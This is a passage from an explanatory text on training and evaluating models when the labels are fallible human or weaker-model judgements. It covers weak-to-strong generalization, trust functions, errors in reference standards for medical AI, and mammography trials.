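The method should be most useful in a new setting where nobody has recorded outcomes, such as a company's first shop in another country. The company may have a good model of sales at home, but applying it unchanged abroad would ignore what local experts know. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the experts the old model's predictions for similar cases, asking them for estimates in the new setting, and then fitting a new model to those estimates.

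A preregistered experiment tested the idea on weather, where the answers could be checked. In it, 1,440 online workers in the United States estimated the average daily high temperature for each month of the year in an American city, a city elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and a city in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half of the workers, chosen at random, had no help. The others could pick one of 18 large American cities for each estimate and see a curve of its temperatures, which stood in for the old model.

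| City to be estimated | Average error without help (°F) | Average error with the American curve (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9 | 15.9 |
| All cities | 16.1 | 12.7 |

The curve helped most with American cities, where it needed little adjustment. People who adjusted it for these cities tended to make it less accurate.

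Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and used the curve instead. This reduced the average error by a further 0.63 degrees for people who had seen an American city's temperatures and by 0.75 degrees for those who had not. It helped most with southern cities and made no clear difference for American ones. The two techniques therefore complemented each other, although the old model contributed far more overall. Replacing each estimate with the average of those for the months before and after worked about as well as the fitted curve.

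As that simple alternative shows, the second step smoothed out jagged estimates by using the fact that temperatures change gradually through the year. But if a person thinks that Sydney is hottest in July, their curve will still peak in July. Each curve also covered only one person's estimates for one city, so the experiment did not test whether a model fitted to estimates for some cities could predict temperatures in others. The company opening a shop abroad would need a model that could do this.

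The participants were not experts, and weather is only one task. For the 10% of participants who scored highest on a weather quiz, adjusting the American curve greatly reduced the errors for southern cities, presumably because more of these participants knew to reverse the seasons. Experts might therefore give much better estimates to train on in an unfamiliar setting, but Hardy's team did not test any.

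## Training strong models on labels from weaker supervisors

Goldberg's formulas learned only from psychologists' ratings, but a large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone trains it on labels, so it might improve on its labellers by much more than the formulas did. Researchers call a person or model a weak supervisor if its labels are less accurate than the model trained on them could be.

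Experts are increasingly the weaker supervisors. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) note in *Trust Functions* that language models sometimes surpass people on complex tasks, which undermines the assumption that people can supervise them reliably. For example, a fine-tuned model beat human experts by a wide margin at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. Training such a model on experts' opinions risks lowering its performance to theirs.

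In mathematics, a developer can often avoid the problem. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step without being able to find the proof itself, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Nothing similar can check advice about a divorce or the quality of a research proposal. Even after researchers had spent about 100 hours carrying out each research idea, reviewers still had to judge the results.

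### A small model in place of the human

It is hard to study this problem directly, because if a model is better than every available judge, nobody can score it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), researchers at OpenAI replaced the human with a small model. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, meaning train it further on one task, and have it label new cases. This is the supervisor.
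2. Fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right on 60% of cases, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 80%, the student recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a share of 0.75. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0.

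The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. They are long out of date, but researchers still use the experimental design. The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, though the margin varied widely.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
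| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Choosing the chatbot reply that people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies |

Larger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap on the language tasks but a smaller share in chess. The preference task, which is closest to human judgement, had the worst results. Its "true" labels were also human preferences, so even full recovery would have shown only that the student could match the raters, not that it could recognise a better reply.

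The confidence method had the most dramatic effect. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's answer and its own:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat f$$

Here $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes", $\hat f$ is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's answer. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If the supervisor then gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 but the student's answer is "no", the target is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so training pushes the student towards "no".

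This method also strengthens the student's confident mistakes, and it sometimes lowered accuracy, such as when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor. The researchers also set the rounding so that half of the answers became "yes", to match their balanced datasets. A developer with unbalanced data would need to estimate the true proportion of "yes" answers. EleutherAI, a research group, later tried several methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a version of this one.

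### Why the student does not simply copy

One explanation is that the student already knows most of what the task requires and mainly learns from the labels which question to answer. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on weak labels, some of them wrong, made the right answers easier to extract from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a case. A simple formula fitted to the original model's activations with true labels was right 72% of the time. A formula fitted in the same way after fine-tuning on weak labels was right 78% of the time, not far below the 82% after fine-tuning on true labels.

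The supervisor and student may also have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that such complementary knowledge explains how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. On this view, the supervisor's accuracy alone won't predict the student's gain, because a student learns little from a supervisor that is similar to it.

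A second explanation is that students don't learn all of their supervisors' errors. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers then made sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on a supervisor that was a simple formula they could reproduce exactly. Goldberg's formulas also benefited from filtering out random errors.

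The third explanation is that training usually ends before the student has fitted the labels completely. On the preference task, when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy rose at first and then fell before it had seen every label once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points on this task and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required true labels. Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, can have a similar effect to stopping early, although the versions Burns's team tried didn't help much. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's error and also warns against training for too long. It concludes that the supervisor needs to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated.

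### When copying wins

With unlimited labels and enough capacity, a student trained to match its supervisor will also reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about newer methods that train a student to match the supervisor's probabilities for each word. The student gets the best possible score on that training objective by exactly matching the supervisor, or a target derived from it.

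Students also tend to copy the supervisor if its answers are very easy to predict. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to the text of every question. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method. In a milder test, they put all the wrong labels on the longest questions. Students learned this pattern much faster than a small model's natural errors.

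Another danger is that the supervisor makes more mistakes on unfamiliar cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes training the student on several supervisors at once and learning how much weight to give each. A student may also pick up a supervisor's weaknesses on tasks outside its training. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned mathematics from a small specialist model. The student's score on a science test rose from 38.9 to 54.4, but its score on following instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9, a drop too small to mean much by itself.

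### More labels can remove the advantage

Theories of why students outperform their supervisors usually rely on the student having some advantage, such as a better representation of the inputs, stronger regularisation or early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a student with none of these advantages. The supervisor and student were both linear models with the same input features and training rule, and both fitted their training labels exactly. The supervisor learned from noisy versions of the true labels, and the student learned from the supervisor's predictions on new cases.

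The student can still outperform its supervisor if it has fewer labels than the formula has inputs. Many formulas then fit the labels, and the training rule selects the one with the smallest weights. This keeps only part of the supervisor's formula, mostly the part that depends on combinations of inputs that vary a lot between cases. If the supervisor's errors are mainly in the rest of the formula, the student loses more of those errors than of what the supervisor got right. Once there are as many labels as inputs, only the supervisor's own formula fits, so the student copies it exactly.

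In simulations with 400 inputs and a supervisor trained on 200 cases, one student began to outperform its supervisor at about 17 labels, while the theory had predicted 15. With noisier data and a different spread of inputs, another student outperformed its supervisor with one or two labels, did worse with 3 to 29, and did better again with more. If every input varies equally and independently, the student can't outperform its supervisor, because it loses knowledge and error in the same proportion.

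A second version gave the student more capacity than the supervisor. For a student with 320 features, a supervisor with 16, and 400 inputs of which 20 matter, the theory's formulas predict that the student outperforms the supervisor with about 45 to 143 labels and again above about 650. In the lower range, the shortage of labels filters out the supervisor's errors, so adding too many labels makes the student worse. In the upper range, the student's limited number of features filters out the errors instead, and more labels only reduce noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcer resource the active bottleneck because it determines how much of the supervisor's error reaches the student.

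These thresholds come from linear models and won't transfer to a language model, but the general pattern may. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models, by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding supervisor labels eventually drove the student's advantage towards zero. A team with a verified subset can check for this by training on several numbers of labels. Without a verified subset, the team could easily miss the problem, because the student's agreement with its supervisor would keep improving.

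### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

If students filter out some errors and keep others, a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students and squared error. In the simplest case, the student's error is

$$R_{\text{student}} = A + \lVert e_{\text{learnable}} \rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, and the second term is the mean square of the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error disappears.

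Suppose $A$ is 0. One supervisor has a squared error of 4, all of it learnable, and another has a squared error of 6, of which only 1 is learnable. The first supervisor is more accurate, but its student has an error of 4, while the second supervisor's student has an error of 1. In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

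A team can't tell from unlabelled cases which situation it is in. In another of their examples, two possible truths are consistent with the same answers from two supervisors. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 under one truth and increases it by 1 under the other. Methods that infer supervisors' quality from their agreement, such as Dawid–Skene, can't distinguish the two without further assumptions. A team can distinguish them with true labels, and the number needed to choose how much weight to give each supervisor grows with the number of supervisors rather than with the size of the student.

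Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. We don't yet know whether real supervisors differ this much. If they do, a careless crowd could provide better training labels than specialists who all follow the same wrong rule, as the corn judges did with ear length. A team can test this by training a model on each group's labels and comparing the models on verified cases.

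### Learning which weak labels to believe

Another approach is to keep only the labels that are probably right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, called a trust function, to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is correct. After training on cases with known answers, the network scores the supervisor's labels on new cases, and the student trains on the highest-scoring labels. The table shows some of the results for the largest students, as percentages of correct answers.

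| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
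| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On general knowledge, students trained on trusted labels did as well as those trained on true labels, within statistical error, in five of eight comparisons. They did better in one and worse in two. In mathematics, filtering the labels improved results only a little. In chess, filtering helped the Qwen student beat the one trained on true labels, but the OLMo student was still far behind.

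Unlike Burns's team, the team reports recovery as the share of the improvement over the *untrained student* that true labels would give, which is a harder test. For the first row, unfiltered labels recovered only 12% by this measure. The 2023 formula would give (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 83%, mostly because the student was much better than its supervisor before it saw any labels. A high share under the 2023 formula may therefore show only that training did not make the student worse.

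Training on the supervisor's labels beat training on true labels, but the two sets of labels covered different puzzles. When trained on the true labels for the puzzles the trust function had selected, the Qwen student scored 43.6, almost the same as with the supervisor's labels. Most of the gain came from choosing puzzles that were good to learn from. The dataset also accepts only one best move, and a chess engine often rated the supervisor's "wrong" moves higher.

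The trust function generalised well to new question sets of a familiar type. When trained on one large multiple-choice test, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones on five others with an average AUC of 0.92. Its AUC was nearly perfect on three sets of science questions but only 0.76 on questions about social situations, the set closest to matters of judgement. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing.

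The method therefore needs true labels for a similar kind of task. The experiments also used the true answers to decide how many general-knowledge labels to keep. The researchers suggest that teams without those answers use a small verified sample to set the cut-off. In their demonstration, this kept 16% of the labels, of which fewer than 10% were wrong.

People don't have activations that a network can read, so a trust function for human labels would need other evidence. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assess the student instead. They train a classifier to identify questions the student can already answer, and use the student's own answers as labels for those. This would also work with human supervisors, but it depends on recognising when the student is right.

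### Whether human experts resemble small models

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. The first is that people's errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. Their students had never learned to imitate small models, but large language models spend most of their training predicting what people write, including common misconceptions, popular prejudices and professional rules of thumb. A student that can easily predict what a radiologist would say may learn to do that instead of predicting the disease. The experiment that put the supervisor's opinion in the question shows how badly this could go, although real students would have to infer the opinion.

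Much of the random error in people's labels would still disappear, as it did with Goldberg's formulas. Shared error is more dangerous because it is often simple enough to learn quickly. For example, if raters tend to prefer longer answers, the student only has to learn to favour length. In De-Arteaga's simulations, much simpler models also learned a bias that every expert always applied.

The second reason is that the student may have read the right answers. Text on the internet includes the work of excellent doctors and chess players, so weak labels may only have to bring out knowledge that more skilled people had already written down. A model that has to do better than anyone has done before would not have that help. Burns's team partly addresses this concern with an experiment in image recognition. The students were models that had learned from photographs without any labels, and the supervisor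 was AlexNet, an older network with 56.6% accuracy. The stronger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 42% of the gap. Weak labels could therefore still bring out knowledge that nobody had written down for the student, though recognising objects is well within human ability.

Most follow-up work still uses models as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggested checking the results with young schoolchildren as labellers, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks the supervisor each question several times to find unreliable answers, and acknowledges that annotators' biases may require different methods. Repeating a question would reveal when a person is guessing, but not when they have a firm misconception, because they would give the same wrong answer each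 time.

Eye screening provides some evidence from human labels. In the Thai screening study, a model trained on doctors' grades missed far fewer moderate or worse cases than the local graders did, as judged by a specialist panel. This isn't a clean test of whether a model can outperform its own supervisors, because other doctors had labelled the training photographs, and averaging over many of them would remove a lot of random error. The study shows that a model trained on human labels can beat typical graders when better graders set the standard, but it can't show what happens when the best specialists are wrong too.

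A team can run a closer test on its own task by recruiting labellers known to be weaker than the best available judges. For instance, medical students could label scans whose diagnosis later tests have confirmed. The team would train the student model on these labels, then measure its accuracy and the share of the labellers' mistakes that it repeats. The team should look separately at mistakes that most labellers made, since the model is most likely to copy those. If the model corrects them, the team has some reason to trust it on similar cases that nobody can verify. This reason weakens as those cases become harder, because the labellers may start to make different mistakes.

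## Measuring accuracy when the test labels are also judgements

A model that is more accurate than its labellers can score lower for it, because most tests compare a model's answers with more labels of the same kind. Suppose the reference standard, the set of labels that a test treats as correct, is right on 90% of cases. One model is right on 95%, and its errors are unrelated to the reference's. It agrees with the reference when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%), so it scores 86%. A second model that copies the reference perfectly is right on only 90% of cases but scores 100%, 14 points higher than the more accurate model.

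### How errors in the reference change a score

For a question with two possible answers, the score is

$$a = rm + (1-r)(1-m) + 2c$$

where $r$ is the reference's accuracy, $m$ is the model's, and $c$ is the covariance between their errors. The covariance is the share of cases on which both are wrong, minus the share expected by chance, $(1-r)(1-m)$. It is zero if the errors are independent. For the copying model it is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, which adds 18 points to the 82% that an equally accurate model with independent errors would score.

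If a model's errors are independent of the reference's, an imperfect reference makes good models look worse than they are and shrinks the gaps between them, but still ranks them correctly as long as it is right more often than not. Correlated errors can reverse the ranking even when a model shares only some of the reference's errors. If the reference gets 10 in every 100 cases wrong, a model with 90% accuracy would share one of those errors by chance. If it shares three, it scores 86%, the same score as a model that is right 95% of the time and whose errors are independent of the reference's. That could easily happen if the model learned from people with the same training as the test's labellers, or if some cases are hard for everyone.

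A team therefore can't infer much about a model's accuracy from its score without knowing how the model's errors relate to the reference's. If the reference has accuracy $r$ and the model agrees with it on a fraction $a$ of cases, the model's true accuracy can be anywhere between $r + a - 1$ and $1 - |r - a|$. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that scores 90% against a reference with 90% accuracy. The model could be perfect, or it could be right on only 80% of cases if it repeats all of the reference's errors and makes as many of its own.

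If the errors are independent, solving the formula for the model's accuracy gives $m = (a + r - 1)/(2r - 1)$. This converts the first model's 86% back to 95%. For the copying model it gives 112.5%, an impossible result that shows the errors are not independent. A milder correlation would give a wrong but plausible answer. Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume independence.

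Many teams instead recheck only the cases on which the model and the reference disagree. In the example, a perfect recheck would raise the first model's score from 86% to 95.5%, which is half a point too high because nobody rechecked the errors it shared with the reference. The copying model would keep its 100%, since it never disagrees with the reference. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports a similar result from a small simulation. A model that found 77% of the relevant documents scored 63% against the human labels and 79% after the disagreements were corrected. Checkers also need to review a random sample of the cases on which the model and the reference agree, as the Thai eye-screening study showed.

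### The highest score that the labels can support

Before setting a target score, a team should work out how well a perfect model would do. With independent errors, a perfect model scores $r$. The team can estimate $r$ from two labellers who are equally accurate and err independently, because they agree on a share $p_o = r^2 + (1-r)^2$ of cases. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2p_o - 1}}{2}$$

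If the labellers agree on 82% of cases, then each is right on 90%, so a perfect model would score 90% against either of them. A team that required a score of 95% before release would only release a model that had learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

Panels raise the ceiling. Resnick's team calculated what a model with 99% accuracy would score if raters erred independently.

| Agreement between raters (kappa) | Score against one rater | Score against the majority of five |
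|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% | 88% |
| 0.41 | 81% | 94% |
| 0.52 | 85% | 96% |
| 0.61 | 88% | 97% |

Scoring models against a panel can still rank them wrongly. In one of the team's constructed examples, two models had true accuracies of 74% and 64%, but scored 63.1% and 63.3% against the majority of three raters. The better model's main advantage was on cases that only 54% of raters got right, so being right on those cases barely raised its score.

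Shared error makes labellers agree more often than they would from accuracy alone, so the estimate of $r$ comes out too high. It also allows a model that predicts the labels to score higher than one that predicts the truth perfectly. In the two hypothetical professions from the first section, experts were equally accurate but correlated with one another at 0.6 and 0.9. In either profession, a model that predicted the truth perfectly would correlate with a single expert's labels at √0.5, or 0.71. A model that also reproduced the shared error would reach √0.6, or 0.77, in the first profession and √0.9, or 0.95, in the second. Researchers can calculate only the higher figure for each profession from the experts' agreement.

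For matters of opinion, the ceiling on accuracy depends on how divided people are. If 70% of people call a comment offensive, no verdict on it can match more than 70% of them. A team can estimate the ceiling by averaging the most common answer's share of the labels over all cases, but the estimate is too high when each case has few labels. With three labels per comment and a true split of 70 to 30, it averages 79%. Using the majority of some labels to predict another label underestimates the ceiling, so the two figures give a range.

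For such tasks, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model agrees with people, whereas scoring against the majority may not. For example, suppose that every comment in a test set is offensive to 60% of people. A model that always answers "offensive" agrees with people 60% of the time but would score nearly 100% against the majority of a large panel.

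### Claims of expert-level performance

Developers often call a model "expert-level" because its score matches that of experts. The comparison is fair only if the model and the experts are scored against the same reference labels and none of them helped to set those labels. If a model and three experts are each right on 90% of cases, with independent errors, the majority of the three experts is right on 97.2%.

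| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another expert | 82% |
| The model with the majority of the three | 88% |
| One expert with a majority that includes their own vote | 91% |

Comparing 88% with 82% makes the model look better than the experts, and comparing it with 91% makes it look worse, although the model and the three experts are equally accurate. To reach 91%, the model would have to be about 93% accurate. A fairer method is to leave out one expert at a time and score both that expert and the model against the others. Even then, a model trained on labels from the same group of experts may have an advantage, because it could have learned the errors they share.

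Resnick and colleagues propose measuring a model by its rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel of raters whose combined answer predicts another rater's label as well as the model does. A model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 4.2 raters before the team calibrated its probabilities and 7.6 after. A model that judged the credibility of news events was equivalent to 0.48 of a rater, so having one person label half of the events would have been about as informative. A poor method of combining the panel's answers can inflate these figures. Reddit votes predicted which of two images people would prefer about as well as 2.4 raters when the team combined the raters' answers optimally, but the figure rose to 11.4 when the team treated the raw share of answers as a probability.

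How well a model appears to perform also depends on which human readings it is compared with. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, the first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, while the full double-reading process found 73.9% with almost the same specificity. A system that found 68% at that specificity would find more cancers than a single radiologist but fewer than the process it might replace. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites a review in which AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies (AUC 0.87 against 0.81) but performed about as well as radiologists' original readings from routine screening. Radiologists in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answer, which might explain part of the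 difference.

### When the model and the labeller see the same image

Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and dentists usually look for it on X-rays. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems for detecting it. In 33 studies, the reference was a person's reading of the same image that the model received. Only six used independent evidence of whether the disease was present at the time. Seventeen reported an agreement statistic for their own labels, with kappa as low as 0.27, and five had identifiable external evaluation. The reviewers did not screen the studies in duplicate, and some studies shared authors or labelling software, so these counts may not represent the whole field.

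An X-ray is a particularly weak basis for a reference because it misses most of the disease. In a study of human cadavers, readers found 27% of the cases confirmed by tissue samples when they used a single digital X-ray, and 89% when they used cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan. If a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, the reader and the model will both miss it, so their errors are correlated even if neither answer was based on the other.

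Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what a high score could then mean. Suppose a model flags 90% of the cases that readers mark as diseased and 2% of those that they mark as healthy. If its answers depend on the disease only through what readers would say, its sensitivity to the disease itself is

$$0.90 \times 0.27 + 0.02 \times 0.73 \approx 0.26$$

This is a scenario rather than a correction, because a real model may detect lesions that readers overlook. Labels from the same image can't show which situation applies.

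Two studies tested one commercial system against different kinds of reference. In the first, the reference was two people's reading of the same X-rays, and the system had a sensitivity of 92.3% on 60 teeth. In the second, the reference was two specialists' reading of CT scans, made without seeing the X-ray results. The system's sensitivity on 339 teeth was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The studies also differed in their patients and design, so the reference may account for only part of the difference between the system's two results. The comparison with clinicians is more informative because both were measured against the same CT reference, although sensitivity alone doesn't show how many false alarms each produced.

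*Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies on grading diabetic retinopathy. It rated the reference standard in 33 as having a low risk of bias because experienced ophthalmologists had done the grading without seeing the model's output. Such blinding stops the model from influencing the labels, but the ophthalmologists may still miss whatever the photograph doesn't show. This matters less for retinopathy than for tooth infections, because the grading scale defines retinopathy largely by visible signs. An expert's reading of the image can be an adequate reference when the target is a visible sign.

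### Using several references

The weakest remedy for a flawed reference is to score models against several references with different flaws, as in outcome cross-validation. A ranking that holds against all of them is more credible than one based on a single reference.

Ratings of school teaching show why this is useful. In 2025 Michael Hardy reported that standard metrics in this field hid both poor labels and poor models. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared these ratings with those of trained experts who had watched the lessons on video, and with estimates of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results that year.

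The language models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not match the learning gains any better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to those gains. Combining the models made the mismatch with learning worse, even when the researchers counted only unanimous votes. A team that used a panel of language models as its reference would therefore have seen high agreement but learned little about teaching.

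The study shows that a model's agreement with the experts' ratings is poor evidence that the model can identify teachers who raise test results. It doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, because the learning estimates are noisy and cover a year of teaching, while each transcript covers part of one lesson. Test results also leave out things that parents and schools value.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

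Latent-class analysis estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests by treating the true answer as an unobserved class. The Dawid–Skene method is one version. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: how common the condition is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. With two tests, there would be only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

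The calculation is simpler if each test is equally accurate on positive and negative cases. Let $q_{12} = 2p_{12} - 1$, where $p_{12}$ is the share of cases on which tests 1 and 2 agree, and define $q_{13}$ and $q_{23}$ in the same way. If the tests are better than guessing and their errors are independent, the accuracy of test 1 is

$$m_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{q_{12}\,q_{13}}{q_{23}}}\right)$$

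If the model has 95% accuracy and two experts each have 90% accuracy, the model agrees with each expert on 86% of cases, and the experts agree with each other on 82%. The square root is then √(0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64) = 0.9, which corresponds to the model's true accuracy of 95%.

Now suppose that the experts share some of their errors and so agree on 92% of cases, although each is still right on only 90%. The formula gives the model an accuracy of 89% and each expert 96%, which reverses their true ranking. In the general version with three tests, no data are left over to check for shared errors. The estimates are most credible when the tests rely on different kinds of evidence, such as a scan, a blood test and a physical examination, so a model and two radiologists who all read the same scan are a poor choice.

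### Tissue samples and follow-up

Test labels are stronger when they are based on evidence other than the model's inputs. A team may be able to collect such evidence for some cases, even if not for all. In medicine, it often comes from tissue samples or from what later happens to the patient.

Labels from patient follow-up can credit a model for results that labels from a human reading would count as errors. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 1,254 breast cancers, 305 of which were found between screenings. The AI system had given 40% of those 305 its highest score. A test that used the radiologists' original decisions as labels would have counted these high scores as false alarms. About 9% of the examinations without cancer also received the highest score, so that score was far from proof of cancer. At the same specificity as the first radiologist, the system found 68.3%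 of all the cancers and the radiologist found 68.6%.

Follow-up has its own biases. Women usually have a biopsy because radiologists recalled them, so a cancer that only the model noticed counts as a false alarm unless it is found before follow-up ends (after two years in the Danish study). Pathologists can also disagree about the same tissue, and definitions of disease change, as the next section explains.

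### Trials that count outcomes

A randomised trial can test whether using a model improves people's outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

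Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. It was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

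The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, sensitivity in the AI group was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would be better evidence.

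The trial tested radiologists working with the system, so it doesn't show how accurate the system is by itself. For a screening programme, the combined result is more useful, especially as AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But such evidence requires very large trials. This one included about 106,000 women, and its comparison of interval cancers was still based on only about 175 cases.

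## Testing on new populations, settings and definitions

The Swedish mammography trial tested AI support with one country's scanners, patients and radiologists. A clinic elsewhere would differ in all three, and models often score worse in new settings. The remedy depends on the cause, which the lower score alone doesn't show.

### Four changes that can lower a score

| What changes | Example | How to isolate it | Likely remedy |
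|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A handheld camera takes blurrier photographs of the same eyes | Photograph the same patients with both cameras | Better photographs, or training on the new kind |
| The mix of cases | The new hospital has more seriously ill patients | Reweight the old test cases to match the new mix | A new threshold, or more training cases of the harder kinds |
| The link between inputs and truth | A blood marker that usually meant infection now mostly reflects a common chronic illness | Compare verified outcomes for patients with similar inputs | Retraining on verified local outcomes |
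| Labelling practice | Local graders refer milder disease | Have both groups of labellers label both sets of cases | A decision about whose labels to follow |

With $X$ for the inputs, $Y^*$ for the true target and $Y$ for the recorded label, the data at any site follow

$$P(X, Y^*, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y^* \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X, Y^*)$$

New cameras and a new mix of cases both change the first factor. A new link between inputs and truth changes the second. A new camera can change the second factor too, because a blurred photograph is weaker evidence about the eye. New labelling practice changes the third. A routine test at the new site compares the model only with $Y$, so a change in any factor can lower the score.

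The mix of cases can change the AUC a lot even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model ranks patients with a disease above 98% of people with minor complaints, but above only 75% of people who are seriously ill with something else. If 80% of the patients without the disease have minor complaints, the AUC is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.93. If only 20% do, the AUC is 0.80.

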